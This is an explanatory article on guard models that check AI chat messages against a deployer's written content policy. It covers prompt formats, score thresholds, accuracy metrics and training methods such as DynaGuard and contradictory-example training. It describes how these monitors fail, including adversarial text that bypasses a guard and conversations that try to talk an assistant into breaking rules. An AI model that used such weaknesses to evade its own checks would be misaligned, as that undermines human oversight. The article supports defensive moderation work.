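# Guard models that enforce a deployer's own written content policy

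## What a guard model is and why deployers want to write its rules

A guard model is a classifier that checks the messages passing between people and an AI system. It takes in text, and in some versions an image, and judges whether the content is allowed or violates a rule. Companies that run chatbots, forums and AI agents use guards to stop harmful requests before an assistant answers them and to hold back unsuitable answers. Many guards come with a list of harms that their makers chose in training. Newer ones often take rules written in ordinary language along with the message, so the business running the product can decide what to block and change the rules by editing a document.

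### Where the guard sits

The guard usually checks the user's message first. If the message passes, it goes to the assistant, the large language model (LLM) that writes the reply. The guard then checks the reply, and the user sees it only if it passes too. The guard only gives a verdict, and the software around it acts on it. The people who build the product decide whether a violation leads to a refusal, a second attempt by the assistant or a review by a human moderator.

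Some products run only one of these checks. Meta describes the trade-off in its documentation for the guard model Llama Guard 4, which appears in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. An input check can block a harmful request before the assistant responds. An output check gives the assistant a chance to respond safely. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the assistant declines, the check can let the refusal through because it is harmless. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced violations more than output checks did, but they also made the system refuse more often. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Llama Guard* that checking requests and checking replies are different tasks, because users generally ask for information and assistants provide it.

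Most assistants have some training in refusing harmful requests, but a separate guard is still useful, mainly because it stays the same when the assistant changes. Developers fine-tune assistants on company data, adapt them to individual customers and replace them with newer models, and any of these steps can change what the assistant will produce. None of them changes the guard's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its verdicts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers of this kind as one layer of a "defense in depth", on top of assistants that the company has already trained to respond safely. Guards can also fail. Llama Guard 4 is itself an LLM that Meta fine-tuned for classification, and Meta warns that adversarial text might bypass it.

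### Rules in the weights and rules in the input

Write *x* for the content and *y* for the verdict. A fixed-taxonomy guard computes

*y* = *f*(*x*).

The rules shaped *f* during training and are not part of its input. Usually, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce those labels. As OpenAI notes, such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. Changing that boundary later requires gathering new examples and retraining the model. Meta trained Llama Guard 4, for example, on a fixed taxonomy of 14 hazard categories, numbered S1 to S14, which range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse.

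A policy-conditioned guard computes

*y* = *f*(*P*, *x*),

where *P* is the policy, the written set of rules, definitions and exceptions. Keep *x* the same and change *P*, and the verdict can change, although the weights inside *f* are what they were. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, put the same idea in terms of probability: their guard estimates how likely a label of "complies" or "violates" is, given a set of rules and a dialogue, and training pushes up the probability of the right label for that pair. Even the names of the violations come from the policy. In Llama Guard 4, S9 always stands for indiscriminate weapons. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a research guard for judging the behaviour of AI agents, a rule's identifier has no meaning beyond the policy that happens to contain it.

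PolicyLM-1B, a small model from Musubi Labs, has a default mode that scores text against a fixed harm taxonomy from NVIDIA. It also has a custom mode in which, according to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, the customer enters category names and short rules and gets a probability for each, without retraining the model.

OpenAI found that fixed classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still classify content better than its policy-reading guard, gpt-oss-safeguard. The case for *f*(*P*, *x*) is therefore strongest where nobody has those examples, or where the rule will change before anyone can collect them.

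The provider is the company that supplies the model, the guard or the hosting platform. The deployer is the business or developer who builds a product on it, and the user is the person typing. With a policy-conditioned guard, the deployer writes *P*, the rules that the user's messages must meet. A provider may still want a fixed minimum, meaning a set of prohibitions that apply in every product whatever the deployer has written, for example on child sexual abuse material. A fixed-taxonomy guard can have this minimum trained into its weights, but a guard that faithfully applies *P* has no obvious place for it.

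### Why one list of harms does not fit

Hoover and colleagues give the example of a medical question-answering service whose owner may want to keep sexual content out but still let patients talk about human anatomy. A provider's fixed list of categories can block too much for this service. Llama Guard 4's erotica category might catch questions about anatomy, though a careful classifier might keep the two apart. Its specialised advice category covers responses that contain specialised medical advice, which, read literally, includes most of what the service is for. The deployer needs a looser rule than the provider's, with an exception that only makes sense for this product.

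A video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game, one of OpenAI's examples, has the opposite problem. This kind of cheating isn't a crime, and none of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories includes it. Before policy-conditioned guards, the forum had to either use a list of forbidden words or label examples to train its own classifier. Now it can write down what counts as cheating and what is an innocent question about strategy, which is far less work.

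In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt was looking at flights on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The site's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. He booked, and later learned from the airline's employees that it did not allow this, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

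Hoover and colleagues rightly cite the dispute as an example of a harm far outside any standard taxonomy. The chatbot's answer was polite and contained nothing dangerous, hateful or obscene. It was wrong only because it contradicted Air Canada's own fare rules. A guard with the rule "do not tell customers that they can claim a bereavement fare after booking" could plausibly have stopped it. This is a guess, since nobody was running such a guard, and it assumes that someone at the airline would have thought to write the rule. A vaguer instruction to block false statements about fares would not help unless the policy also stated the fares.

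Some conflicts have no single right answer. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. A guard that computes *f*(*x*) has to give both products the same verdict, unless the surrounding conversation reveals which product it is serving.

### How to count a guard's mistakes

Researchers calculate all the accuracy figures they publish for guards from simple counts. Suppose the game forum runs 1,000 posts through its guard, and 50 of them actually break the cheating rule. The guard flags 60 posts, of which 40 break the rule and 20 do not.

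Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that it flags by mistake, 20 of 950, or about 2%. F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. A guard that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 5%, and its F1 would be under 10%.

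Many guards return a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer picks a threshold above which content counts as violating. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on Mistral's guard, uses 0.5. Raising the threshold makes a guard more reluctant to flag. For the invented forum, the effect might look like this:

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Real violations among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
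| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 2.1% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 35 | 30 | 86% | 60% | 0.5% | 71% |

F1 hardly changes, but the forum's moderators would deal with 15 fewer false alarms, and 10 more posts about cheating would stay up. Which setting is better depends on how much a missed violation harms the forum, which F1 does not measure.

Real guards can do much worse than this example. In Meta's own tests on English text, checking outputs only, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61%. With the same recall and false positive rate on a stream of 1,000 messages containing 50 violations, it would catch about 35 of them and flag about 105 innocent messages. Only a quarter of its flags would be right, and F1 would drop to about 37%. F1 would drop because violations are rarer in this stream, so false alarms make up more of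 the flags, even though the guard itself is no worse. F1 figures from two different test sets are therefore a poor basis for comparing guards.

### From word lists to written policies

Automated filters are much older than LLMs. In 1996, residents of Scunthorpe in England could not sign up for the internet service AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

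By 2023 developers could send text to moderation services built on machine learning. Perspective API scored comments for toxicity, insults, threats and a few related qualities. OpenAI's Moderation API had eleven categories, and Microsoft's Azure service had four, each with a severity grade from 0 to 6. Inan and colleagues at Meta tried these services as guards for AI assistants and found three limitations. Each service enforced one fixed policy, none separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in an assistant's reply, and customers could not fine-tune the models for their own purposes because they could reach the services only over the internet.

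Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter LLM that anyone could download, in December 2023. The team drew its training and test data from 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and responses, sorted under six harm categories. Llama Guard is harder to classify than its successors because its input includes the list of categories and their descriptions, so in form it computes *f*(*P*, *x*). Inan and colleagues reported some success with replacing the categories with ones absent from its training. But a guard can accept a policy as input and still apply it badly. Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a custom category for policy violations and tested it on many sorts of business rules, in conversations that included attempts to trick the assistant. Its F1 was 13.1%.

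Guards built around the deployer's policy came soon afterwards. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) suggests that the start-up released its first CoPE model, short for "content policy evaluator", around the end of 2024. In 2025 the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One released DynaGuard, described in a paper by Hoover and colleagues, and a training set of 40,000 different policies. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters. It is a reasoning guard, which writes out how the policy applies to the content before it gives a verdict, so a developer can read the reasoning. OpenAI conceded that this takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on everything a large platform carries. Companies also kept releasing guards with fixed categories. Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, and Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard,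 which reports a risk level and a category, that September.

In 2026 developers focused on making policy-conditioned guards small and fast. On 4 August Mistral released Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that can run on a single 16 GB graphics card. The deployer phrases the policy as a yes-or-no question. In September TypeSafe launched Jev, a general-purpose model rather than a guard. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, presented it as a way to get quick, structured decisions for use inside software. Jev generates no text. It takes a document and a set of questions and returns numbers, such as a probability for each yes-or-no question (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Willison preferred the name "decision model" for this type, and guard makers have adopted it.

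Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B, which joined a shared collection of open safety models on 6 October, is a decision model in this sense. It scores several categories of a deployer's policy in one pass, and Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat, where platforms had long relied on fixed classifiers because text-generating models took seconds per check. Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1, the successor to the larger model described in *CoPE-B-A4B*, followed on 22 October. It also answers many policy questions at once, and deployers can download it and run it on their own machines. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports that CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766 and Llama Guard 4 scores 0.045 on the company's own benchmark of how well verdicts follow the supplied policy. The model in *Jev-Guard* (2026), also released in October, first follows an editable tree of policies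 down to the one that applies, then judges the content against it.

Developers also still release single-purpose detectors. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Few deployers would have a legitimate reason to redefine that category.

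## What goes into the guard and what comes out

An LLM-based guard usually receives the policy *P* and the content *x* as a single text. The deployer's software builds this text from a template each time a message arrives, then interprets the guard's output. Guards differ in how they lay out the policy and even more in their output, which can be a single word, a written argument or a set of numbers.

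### The four parts of a Llama Guard prompt

Inan and colleagues divided Llama Guard's input into four parts: guidelines, an instruction about whose messages to judge, the conversation, and a description of the answer they wanted. Meta has kept this layout through Llama Guard 4.

The guidelines are a numbered list of categories with descriptions. For the first Llama Guard, they ran from O1 (violence and hate) to O6 (self-harm), and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the full text. Each category lists what the assistant should not do and what it can do. Under O5, regulated or controlled substances, the assistant should not encourage or help people to consume such drugs, but it can discuss their use and give general information about their effects. These rules don't clearly cover a question about a safe dose. A deployer can rewrite them to cover it, because the categories are ordinary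 text that software pastes into the template. Inan and colleagues also trained the guard on prompts with some categories missing, so that it would apply only the ones it was given.

One word in the guard's input, "User" or "Agent", sets whose messages it judges, so the same model can check either requests or replies.

What belongs in the conversation depends on whose message the developer is checking. In the template for Llama Guard 4, on a second page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a developer checking a user's message must leave out the assistant's answer. A developer checking the answer includes both, because a reply like "two every four hours" means little without the question before it. Under the template, the guard is supposed to judge only the last message from the chosen speaker, using earlier turns as context.

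The first line of the guard's output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, for example "S1,S2". A short program can parse this output to determine whether to block the message.

### Turning the first word into a score

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it computes a number called a logit for every token it knows, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens and one of them always comes first, so the logits at that position show how close the decision was. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the calculation for their own guard, which works the same way:

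score = exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>safe</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>)),

where *z* is the logit. If the logits were 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score would be about 0.73. The guard would write "unsafe", but a deployer who had set the threshold at 0.8 would let the message through anyway.

This score measures how likely the guard is to find at least one violation across the whole list of categories. The codes on the second line have no scores of their own. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the prompt and read the first token again. "Unsafe" then means only that the content violates that category, so a guard given only the weapons category should label a racist insult safe. This method takes one call per category.

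The score also depends on how the deployer words the category. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* (2024), the developer celmore25 reported giving Llama Guard 2 a rule against discussing competitors of JP Morgan. The guard kept answering "safe" to a test conversation in which a bank customer asked about a savings account at Goldman Sachs. Someone from Meta's Llama team replied that the original prompt produced an "unsafe" score of 0.020. The score rose to 0.148 when the rule also prohibited mentioning competitors and named a few, including Goldman Sachs. It reached 0.202 with a note after the conversation stating that Goldman Sachs was a competitor and that the conversation therefore engaged with one. The score was still far below 0.5, even though the note nearly gave the guard the answer.

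Meta advised writing fuller guidelines and choosing a different threshold, or fine-tuning the model. With the longer rule, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught this message. But one message can't show how many innocent banking questions would also score above 0.1, so a deployer would need labelled examples before relying on that threshold.

### A policy in prose and an answer with reasons

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy in the system message, where chat models normally receive a developer's standing instructions, and the content in the user message. The policy can be a full document with headings, definitions and exceptions.

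The guard gives its written reasoning and its decision in separate channels. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the safety-tools nonprofit ROOST, a developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium (the default) or high in the system message. Higher effort lets the guard follow several sections of a policy and work out how they interact, while low effort gives faster answers in simple cases. OpenAI advises against showing the reasoning to ordinary users.

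Deployers also choose the form of the decision. The simplest is a single digit, 1 for a violation and 0 for none. They can instead ask for the code of the violated rule, or for several rule codes with a sentence or two of explanation. OpenAI recommends requesting an explanation because the guard then reasons more carefully and often catches details it would otherwise miss, but gives no figures for the improvement.

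The fullest version of this record has a confidence field, with values such as "high". The guard writes this value as text, and it has no direct connection to the probability that a deployer can read from Llama Guard's first token. A reasoning guard's first token only starts its reasoning. By the time the guard writes the final 0 or 1, the reasoning has usually settled on one answer, so the probability of that digit is probably not much use as a score either. A deployer who wants this guard to be stricter would normally edit the policy.

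A deployer can put several policies in one prompt and get a decision on each. OpenAI found that each added policy causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" and suggests experimenting with how many to include. In its own test of this ability, OpenAI counts an answer as correct only if the guard gets every policy right for that piece of content. A guard that was right 95% of the time on each of five policies, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 77% of the time.

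*AdaGuard* also writes an analysis first, but its verdict is a list of the rules that the content violates, in the order they appear in the policy, or a special marker if there are none. It writes one analysis for the whole policy rather than a separate explanation for each rule. Small differences in a rule's wording can change the list. For example, an AI agent that tries and fails to delete a file violates a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

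### Writing a policy that a guard can apply

In the user guide, OpenAI and ROOST recommend organising a policy like the manuals that human moderators use, with separate sections for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples.

The instructions specify what the guard should decide and exactly how it should answer. OpenAI suggests giving the answer format near the top and repeating it just before the examples. The format matters because the answer usually goes to a program, and a program built to read a 0 or 1 may fail if it gets a sentence.

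If a policy does not define its terms, the guard has to infer what they cover. The guide's sample spam policy defines "unsolicited promotion" as promotion without a request from the user or an existing relationship. That is enough to distinguish a welcome guide for a new subscriber from an advert for an online course sent to a stranger, although both are promotional. The JP Morgan rule did not define "competitors", so the guard had to infer which banks counted.

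The criteria describe both violating and acceptable content. A guard given only a list of violations may flag anything on the same subject. The sample spam policy, for instance, allows sloppy formatting and vague claims about a product's benefits, which might otherwise look like spam.

Examples should lie close to the boundary between safe and violating content, since the guard would probably judge obvious cases correctly without them. OpenAI's template has room for four to six short examples, with both labels represented. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used two to four per category and chose safe examples that were easy to mistake for violations.

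OpenAI also advises leaving out words like "generally" and "usually", which leave the guard to work out the exceptions. The policy should send truly unclear cases to a human reviewer and state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The spam policy has separate labels for spam and for requests to produce it. A policy that only defines spam might miss a user asking an assistant for a sales message with ten links, because the user hasn't sent any spam yet.

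OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, for its own guard only. The guard can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but long policies may cause errors, and policies that are too short lack detail. OpenAI bases the recommended range on early testing and tells developers to try other lengths. ROOST found that teams using Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B did not need to shorten their policies to fit. But Musubi's PolicyLM-1B has room for only 2,048 tokens of policy and content combined, and the advice on Baseten's page is to give each category one or two lines with the decisive clause first.

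Deployers can start from an existing policy. OpenAI, for example, has released teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and encourages developers to adapt them. Any policy is worth testing on old content before it goes live, because the test tends to reveal overly broad definitions that flag many harmless posts.

### A separate score for each rule

A deployer with 20 rules often needs to know which ones a message broke. A threat might go to an urgent review queue, while an insult only gets a warning. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that apply written policies, covers two ways to check. The guard can read the whole policy and list every violated rule, or it can judge one rule at a time while software combines the answers. Judging one rule at a time is easier but takes more calls.

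Mistral's Shieldstral is built for the second approach. Its input contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question, and the content. It answers with one token, and the score comes from the same formula as Llama Guard's, with "yes" and "no" in place of "unsafe" and "safe". Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* tells deployers to send a separate question for each policy. Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives an example in which a message containing an insult followed by a vague threat is checked in three separate calls. The message scores 0.007 for hate speech, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats.

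The deployer can instead list all the categories in the instruction and ask a single broad question, such as whether the content is unsafe. This takes only one call, but the single score it returns doesn't show which category caused it.

PolicyLM-1B returns a score for every category at once. Its input is a task description, then the categories, each preceded by a special marker, and then the content. According to Baseten, the scorer converts the model's internal state at each marker into a probability for that category. The software compares the highest probability with the threshold to decide whether to flag the message.

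For a deployer's own categories, PolicyLM-1B's default threshold is only 0.115, and a setting meant to reduce false alarms raises it to 0.435. The model's scores in this mode are compressed towards the low end of the scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss many violations. A score of 0.2 counts as a violation under PolicyLM-1B's default but is well below Shieldstral's, so deployers who switch guards need to set their thresholds again.

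CoPE-B-S1 also reads its answers directly from the input without generating text, whereas CoPE-B-A4B returned a single yes-or-no token, according to ROOST. Judging many policies together is difficult, Zentropi explains, because when a text-generating model answers several questions in one prompt, one answer can sway the next. A message that clearly counts as harassment may then look more like hate speech too. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions one at a time before taking a sensitive action. This fits OpenAI's experience that adding policies reduces accuracy somewhat.

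### Settings that change with each request

OpenGuardrails, an open-source guard platform, lets deployers choose the active categories and the threshold for each request. Wang and Li give the examples of a bank that concentrates on data leaks and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing site that turns off the filter for political content. One company could also use different settings for adult and teenage accounts without running two guards. However, choosing categories from a menu is more limited than writing rules. A deployer can turn off the political content filter but can't use that setting to specify which political content is acceptable.

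The names of the threshold settings are easy to get backwards. Wang and Li map "low", "medium" and "high" to thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but elsewhere they describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of a violation, which requires a low threshold. An administrator who picks 0.7 because it is labelled "high" will get fewer flags than at the lower settings.

Wang and Li also argue that Qwen3Guard can't support this kind of adjustment, because its answer starts with the label "Safety:" rather than with the verdict. This seems too strong, since the verdict comes right after the label and a developer who runs the model could read the probabilities there. Qwen3Guard's built-in control is coarser. The model marks some content as controversial, and the deployer chooses whether to treat all of it as safe or all of it as unsafe.

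The choice of threshold can change the outcome in a borderline case. In an example from Mistral AI, a children's learning platform has a policy against prompts that could lead to language or themes unsuitable for under-tens. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531, so Shieldstral flags it at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but passes it at 0.7.

### One message under two policies

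Suppose someone types: "My friend weighs 60 kg and wants to try MDMA on Saturday. How much should I give her?" The message could reach a school's homework assistant or a chatbot run by a harm-reduction charity, which tries to make drug use less dangerous for people who are going to use drugs anyway. The school's policy is:

> Violates: asking how much of a drug to take, what to mix it with, or how to buy or sell it.
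> Allowed: asking what drugs do to the body, what the law is, or where to get help.
> "Drug" means any illegal drug, alcohol, or medicine taken without a prescription.
> Examples: "How many of these can I take?" violates. "Why do people overheat on MDMA?" is allowed.

The charity's policy is:

> Violates: asking for help to sell or supply drugs, or to give them to someone who has not agreed.
> Allowed: asking about doses, mixing, drug testing or the signs of an overdose.
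> "Drug" means any illegal drug, alcohol, or medicine taken without a prescription.
> Examples: "Where can I find buyers at the festival?" violates. "Is a second pill risky?" is allowed.

The table shows how a guard might score this message and two others. All the numbers are invented.

| Message | Score under the school's policy | Score under the charity's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much MDMA should I give my friend? | 0.93 | 0.41 |
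| What does MDMA do to the brain? It's for biology homework. | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| What should I charge for ten pills? | 0.96 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both organisations get what they want. The school blocks the questions about dose and price and allows the homework question. The charity blocks only the question about price.

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the school block a pupil's biology homework and the charity block the kind of question it exists to answer. Raising it to 0.7 changes nothing for the school, but the charity starts helping someone price pills. For these three messages, any threshold between 0.34 and 0.93 works for the school, but the charity needs one between 0.41 and 0.58.

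Changing the threshold is also a poor substitute for changing the policy. If the charity had used the school's rules, it would have needed a threshold between 0.93 and 0.96 to answer the question about dose and still block the one about price. A slight rewording of either message could move its score to the wrong side of that threshold.

The charity's margin is narrow because its policy allows questions about doses but prohibits help with supplying drugs, and a question about giving MDMA to a friend could count as both. A reasoning guard's written explanation might reveal this conflict, but staff who saw only a score of 0.41 would have to find it themselves. If they want the chatbot to answer, they can add a line such as "sharing with a friend who has agreed does not count as supplying". The score for the dosage question might then fall to 0.15, again an invented number, and any threshold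 between 0.15 and 0.58 would work for all three messages.

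## How a guard is trained to follow rules it has not seen

The school and the harm-reduction charity can share a guard only if its verdicts follow whichever policy it is given, and putting the policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a developer trains a guard on 10,000 labelled messages, with the school's policy in every prompt. Because the policy never changes, the guard can get every label right by learning which kinds of message the school blocks, without using the written rules. If the charity then supplies its own policy, the guard may keep blocking questions about doses.

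Bai, He and colleagues (2026) call this a shortcut between surface patterns in the content and fixed labels in *SingGuard*, the technical report on a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group. The remedy is to train the guard on examples whose correct label depends on the policy. If the dosage question is labelled a violation under the school's policy and allowed under the charity's, a guard that ignores the policy will get one of them wrong. Developers produce such examples in several ways, some of which require the guard to read the policy much more closely than others.

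### Removing and renumbering categories

The 13,997 examples annotated for the first Llama Guard all follow one taxonomy, so a model trained on them could easily memorise it. Inan and colleagues took users' opening messages from a dataset Anthropic had collected, and used an internal Llama model to write replies, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally looks for weaknesses in models, then labelled the messages and replies. About three-quarters of the examples went into training. The categories are very uneven in size, with 3,915 user messages under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm.

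To make the guard use the list in its prompt, the team altered the list. Take the message "Who will deliver cannabis to my student hall without checking ID?", which violates only the category on regulated or controlled substances. These are the prompts that the team's three alterations could produce from it:

| Alteration | Categories in the prompt | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All six, with substances as O5 | unsafe, O5 |
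| Remove some categories that the message does not violate | Violence and hate, criminal planning, and substances as O5 | unsafe, O5 |
| Remove every category that the message violates | The five others | safe |
| Shuffle the category numbers | All six, with substances as O2 | unsafe, O2 |

Removing categories that a message doesn't violate teaches the guard that the message is still unacceptable under a shorter list. Shuffling the category numbers stops the guard from learning that drugs are always O5, so it has to take the code from the prompt.

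Removing the violated category from the policy teaches the guard to pass a harm that the policy does not list. The message about cannabis does not change, but its correct label is now "safe". The same applies to the most serious categories, so a request for methods of self-harm is labeled "safe" in training whenever the self-harm category is missing. If a deployer leaves that category out by accident, the guard may therefore pass such requests.

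Some of these new labels may also be wrong. In the example, the alteration switches the label to "safe" even though criminal planning is still on the list and its description covers help with specific criminal activities. Under Meta's guidelines, labellers use that category only when no other harm type fits. With the substances category removed, criminal planning arguably applies.

A bigger limitation is that the guard is trained on only the same six categories. It learns to track which ones are switched on, and it can do that by memorising what each one means. This training doesn't teach it to apply a new rule, such as one about bereavement fares or cheating in a video game.

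### From 500 rules to 40,000 policies

Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench, the training and test data for DynaGuard, around rules of that kind. They first wrote about 500 rules by hand. To keep the rules varied, they worked from 25 general topics, such as tone, returns and medical anatomy, and a list of 204 industries. One rule allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. Another requires the assistant to call the sales team if a customer has a budget over $90,000. They then used three commercial LLMs to expand the collection to 5,000 rules, and reviewed it by hand to remove ambiguous or badly written ones.

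A program combined rules on similar themes into policies, and an LLM reworded them so that the same sentence didn't keep appearing. This produced 40,000 different policies. The median policy in the training set has four rules and the longest has 103. For each policy, an LLM wrote a conversation between a fictional customer and a company's assistant. In some conversations, the customer tries to talk the assistant into breaking the rules.

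Labelling these conversations was difficult because the team wanted a task that would challenge even strong LLMs but needed an LLM to supply the answers. The team therefore split up the policies and had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time, which LLMs do best. A conversation counted as a violation if it broke any rule. The guard has to learn to judge a conversation against all the rules at once.

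Small errors on single rules can add up over a long policy. Three people checked 743 training examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels. That is good for synthetic data, but it leaves about one in 14 of these harder labels in doubt.

### The loss and the reward

DynaGuard's training starts with supervised learning, in which the guard sees the rules *r*, the conversation *x* and the correct label *y*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

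*L* = −log *P*(*y* | *r*, *x*),

where *P*(*y* | *r*, *x*) is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The penalty for being confidently wrong is therefore much larger than the penalty for being slightly unsure.

Although *r* appears in the formula, the loss by itself doesn't force the guard to use it. The data have to do that. Suppose the same conversation appears under two policies with opposite labels. A guard that ignores *r* must give "violates" the same probability *p* both times, so its average loss is

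−½ [log *p* + log(1 − *p*)].

Without reading the rules, a guard can get the loss no lower than log 2, or about 0.69, which happens when *p* is 0.5 and the guard is only guessing. A guard that reads the rules can bring the loss close to zero.

For a third of the examples, the target also includes written reasoning before the label, so DynaGuard can either reason first or answer directly.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the guard produces its own answers and a reward tells the training algorithm which ones were good. DynaGuard uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. (The "policy" in this name is the model's way of choosing its output, not a set of written rules.) For each conversation and its rules, the guard writes several answers, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

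advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and six of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how much the guard can change in one step. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the guard learns nothing from the example. With GRPO, the guard therefore learns mostly from cases it sometimes gets wrong.

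### What the unfamiliar rules add

The full DynaGuard recipe combines 40,000 DynaBench examples with 40,000 from four public safety datasets, which Hoover and colleagues rewrote as policies such as "Do not print harmful content". It then applies GRPO to 11,000 examples. To find out what each source contributes, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose LLM, on different selections of this data. They tested each version on WildGuard, which covers conventional harms, and on DynaBench, whose test policies share no rules with the training set.

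| Training data for Qwen3-4B | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guard training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench data only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each, same total | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with twice as many supervised examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on safety data made the model a good safety classifier but barely helped it apply business rules, raising its DynaBench score by less than seven points. Training on DynaBench data improved results on both tests, adding 27 points on WildGuard even though the DynaBench training set contains no standard safety taxonomy. So training on varied rules carries over to conventional harms much better than the reverse.

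DynaBench's training data isn't a complete substitute for the safety data, since the model trained only on DynaBench still finished almost 12 points behind on WildGuard. Each kind of data also favors its own test. The safety data include WildGuard's own training examples, and one team made both DynaBench's training and test sets, so the test rules are new but probably similar in style to the training rules. Training on a mix of the two is a compromise and doesn't give the best results of both.

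In a second comparison, the model scored 75.9 on DynaBench and 53.2 on WildGuard when trained only on DynaBench data and labels. After training with written reasoning and GRPO, it scored 75.4 and 68.0. The extra training didn't improve the DynaBench score, but it added about 15 points on WildGuard, which is a different kind of task. Because the team added reasoning and GRPO together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

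### The same content under opposing policies

Hoover and colleagues wrote conversations to suit each policy, which allows a weaker version of the shortcut. For example, a customer's repeated requests for an exception may be a hint that the assistant will break a rule, whatever the rule is. Counterfactual training removes such hints by keeping the content, changing the policy and relabeling the content under the new policy.

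Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, used their version, "contradictory example training", to train Zentropi's CoPE-A-9B, a 9-billion-parameter guard. In each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they wrote a moderately strict seed policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also wrote three to five slightly edited versions of each of the five policies, for example by removing one protected group from the definition of hate speech. That gave 15 to 25 policies per seed, all applied to the same content.

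The two kinds of variant train different skills. The team reworded the strictness variants, so the guard can't recognise a policy by its phrasing. It didn't reword the small-edit variants, so the guard has to detect that a single group is missing from a long list. The policies don't need to be sensible to be useful for training. The training set contains no consistent view of what is offensive, so a guard that relied on a general sense of it would keep failing.

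The method only works if each policy gives a clear answer. With a rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", the guard can rely on its own notion of offensiveness and usually be right. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore tested their policies for ambiguity with a procedure they call "binocular labeling". They wrote a policy, asked an LLM to reword it without changing its meaning, and used an automated labelling tool to apply both versions to the same content. The team accepted the labels that matched and had people review the content where they differed. The reviewers often found a word or an edge case that the policy had left open. The team then revised the policy and repeated the process until the labels from the two versions agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

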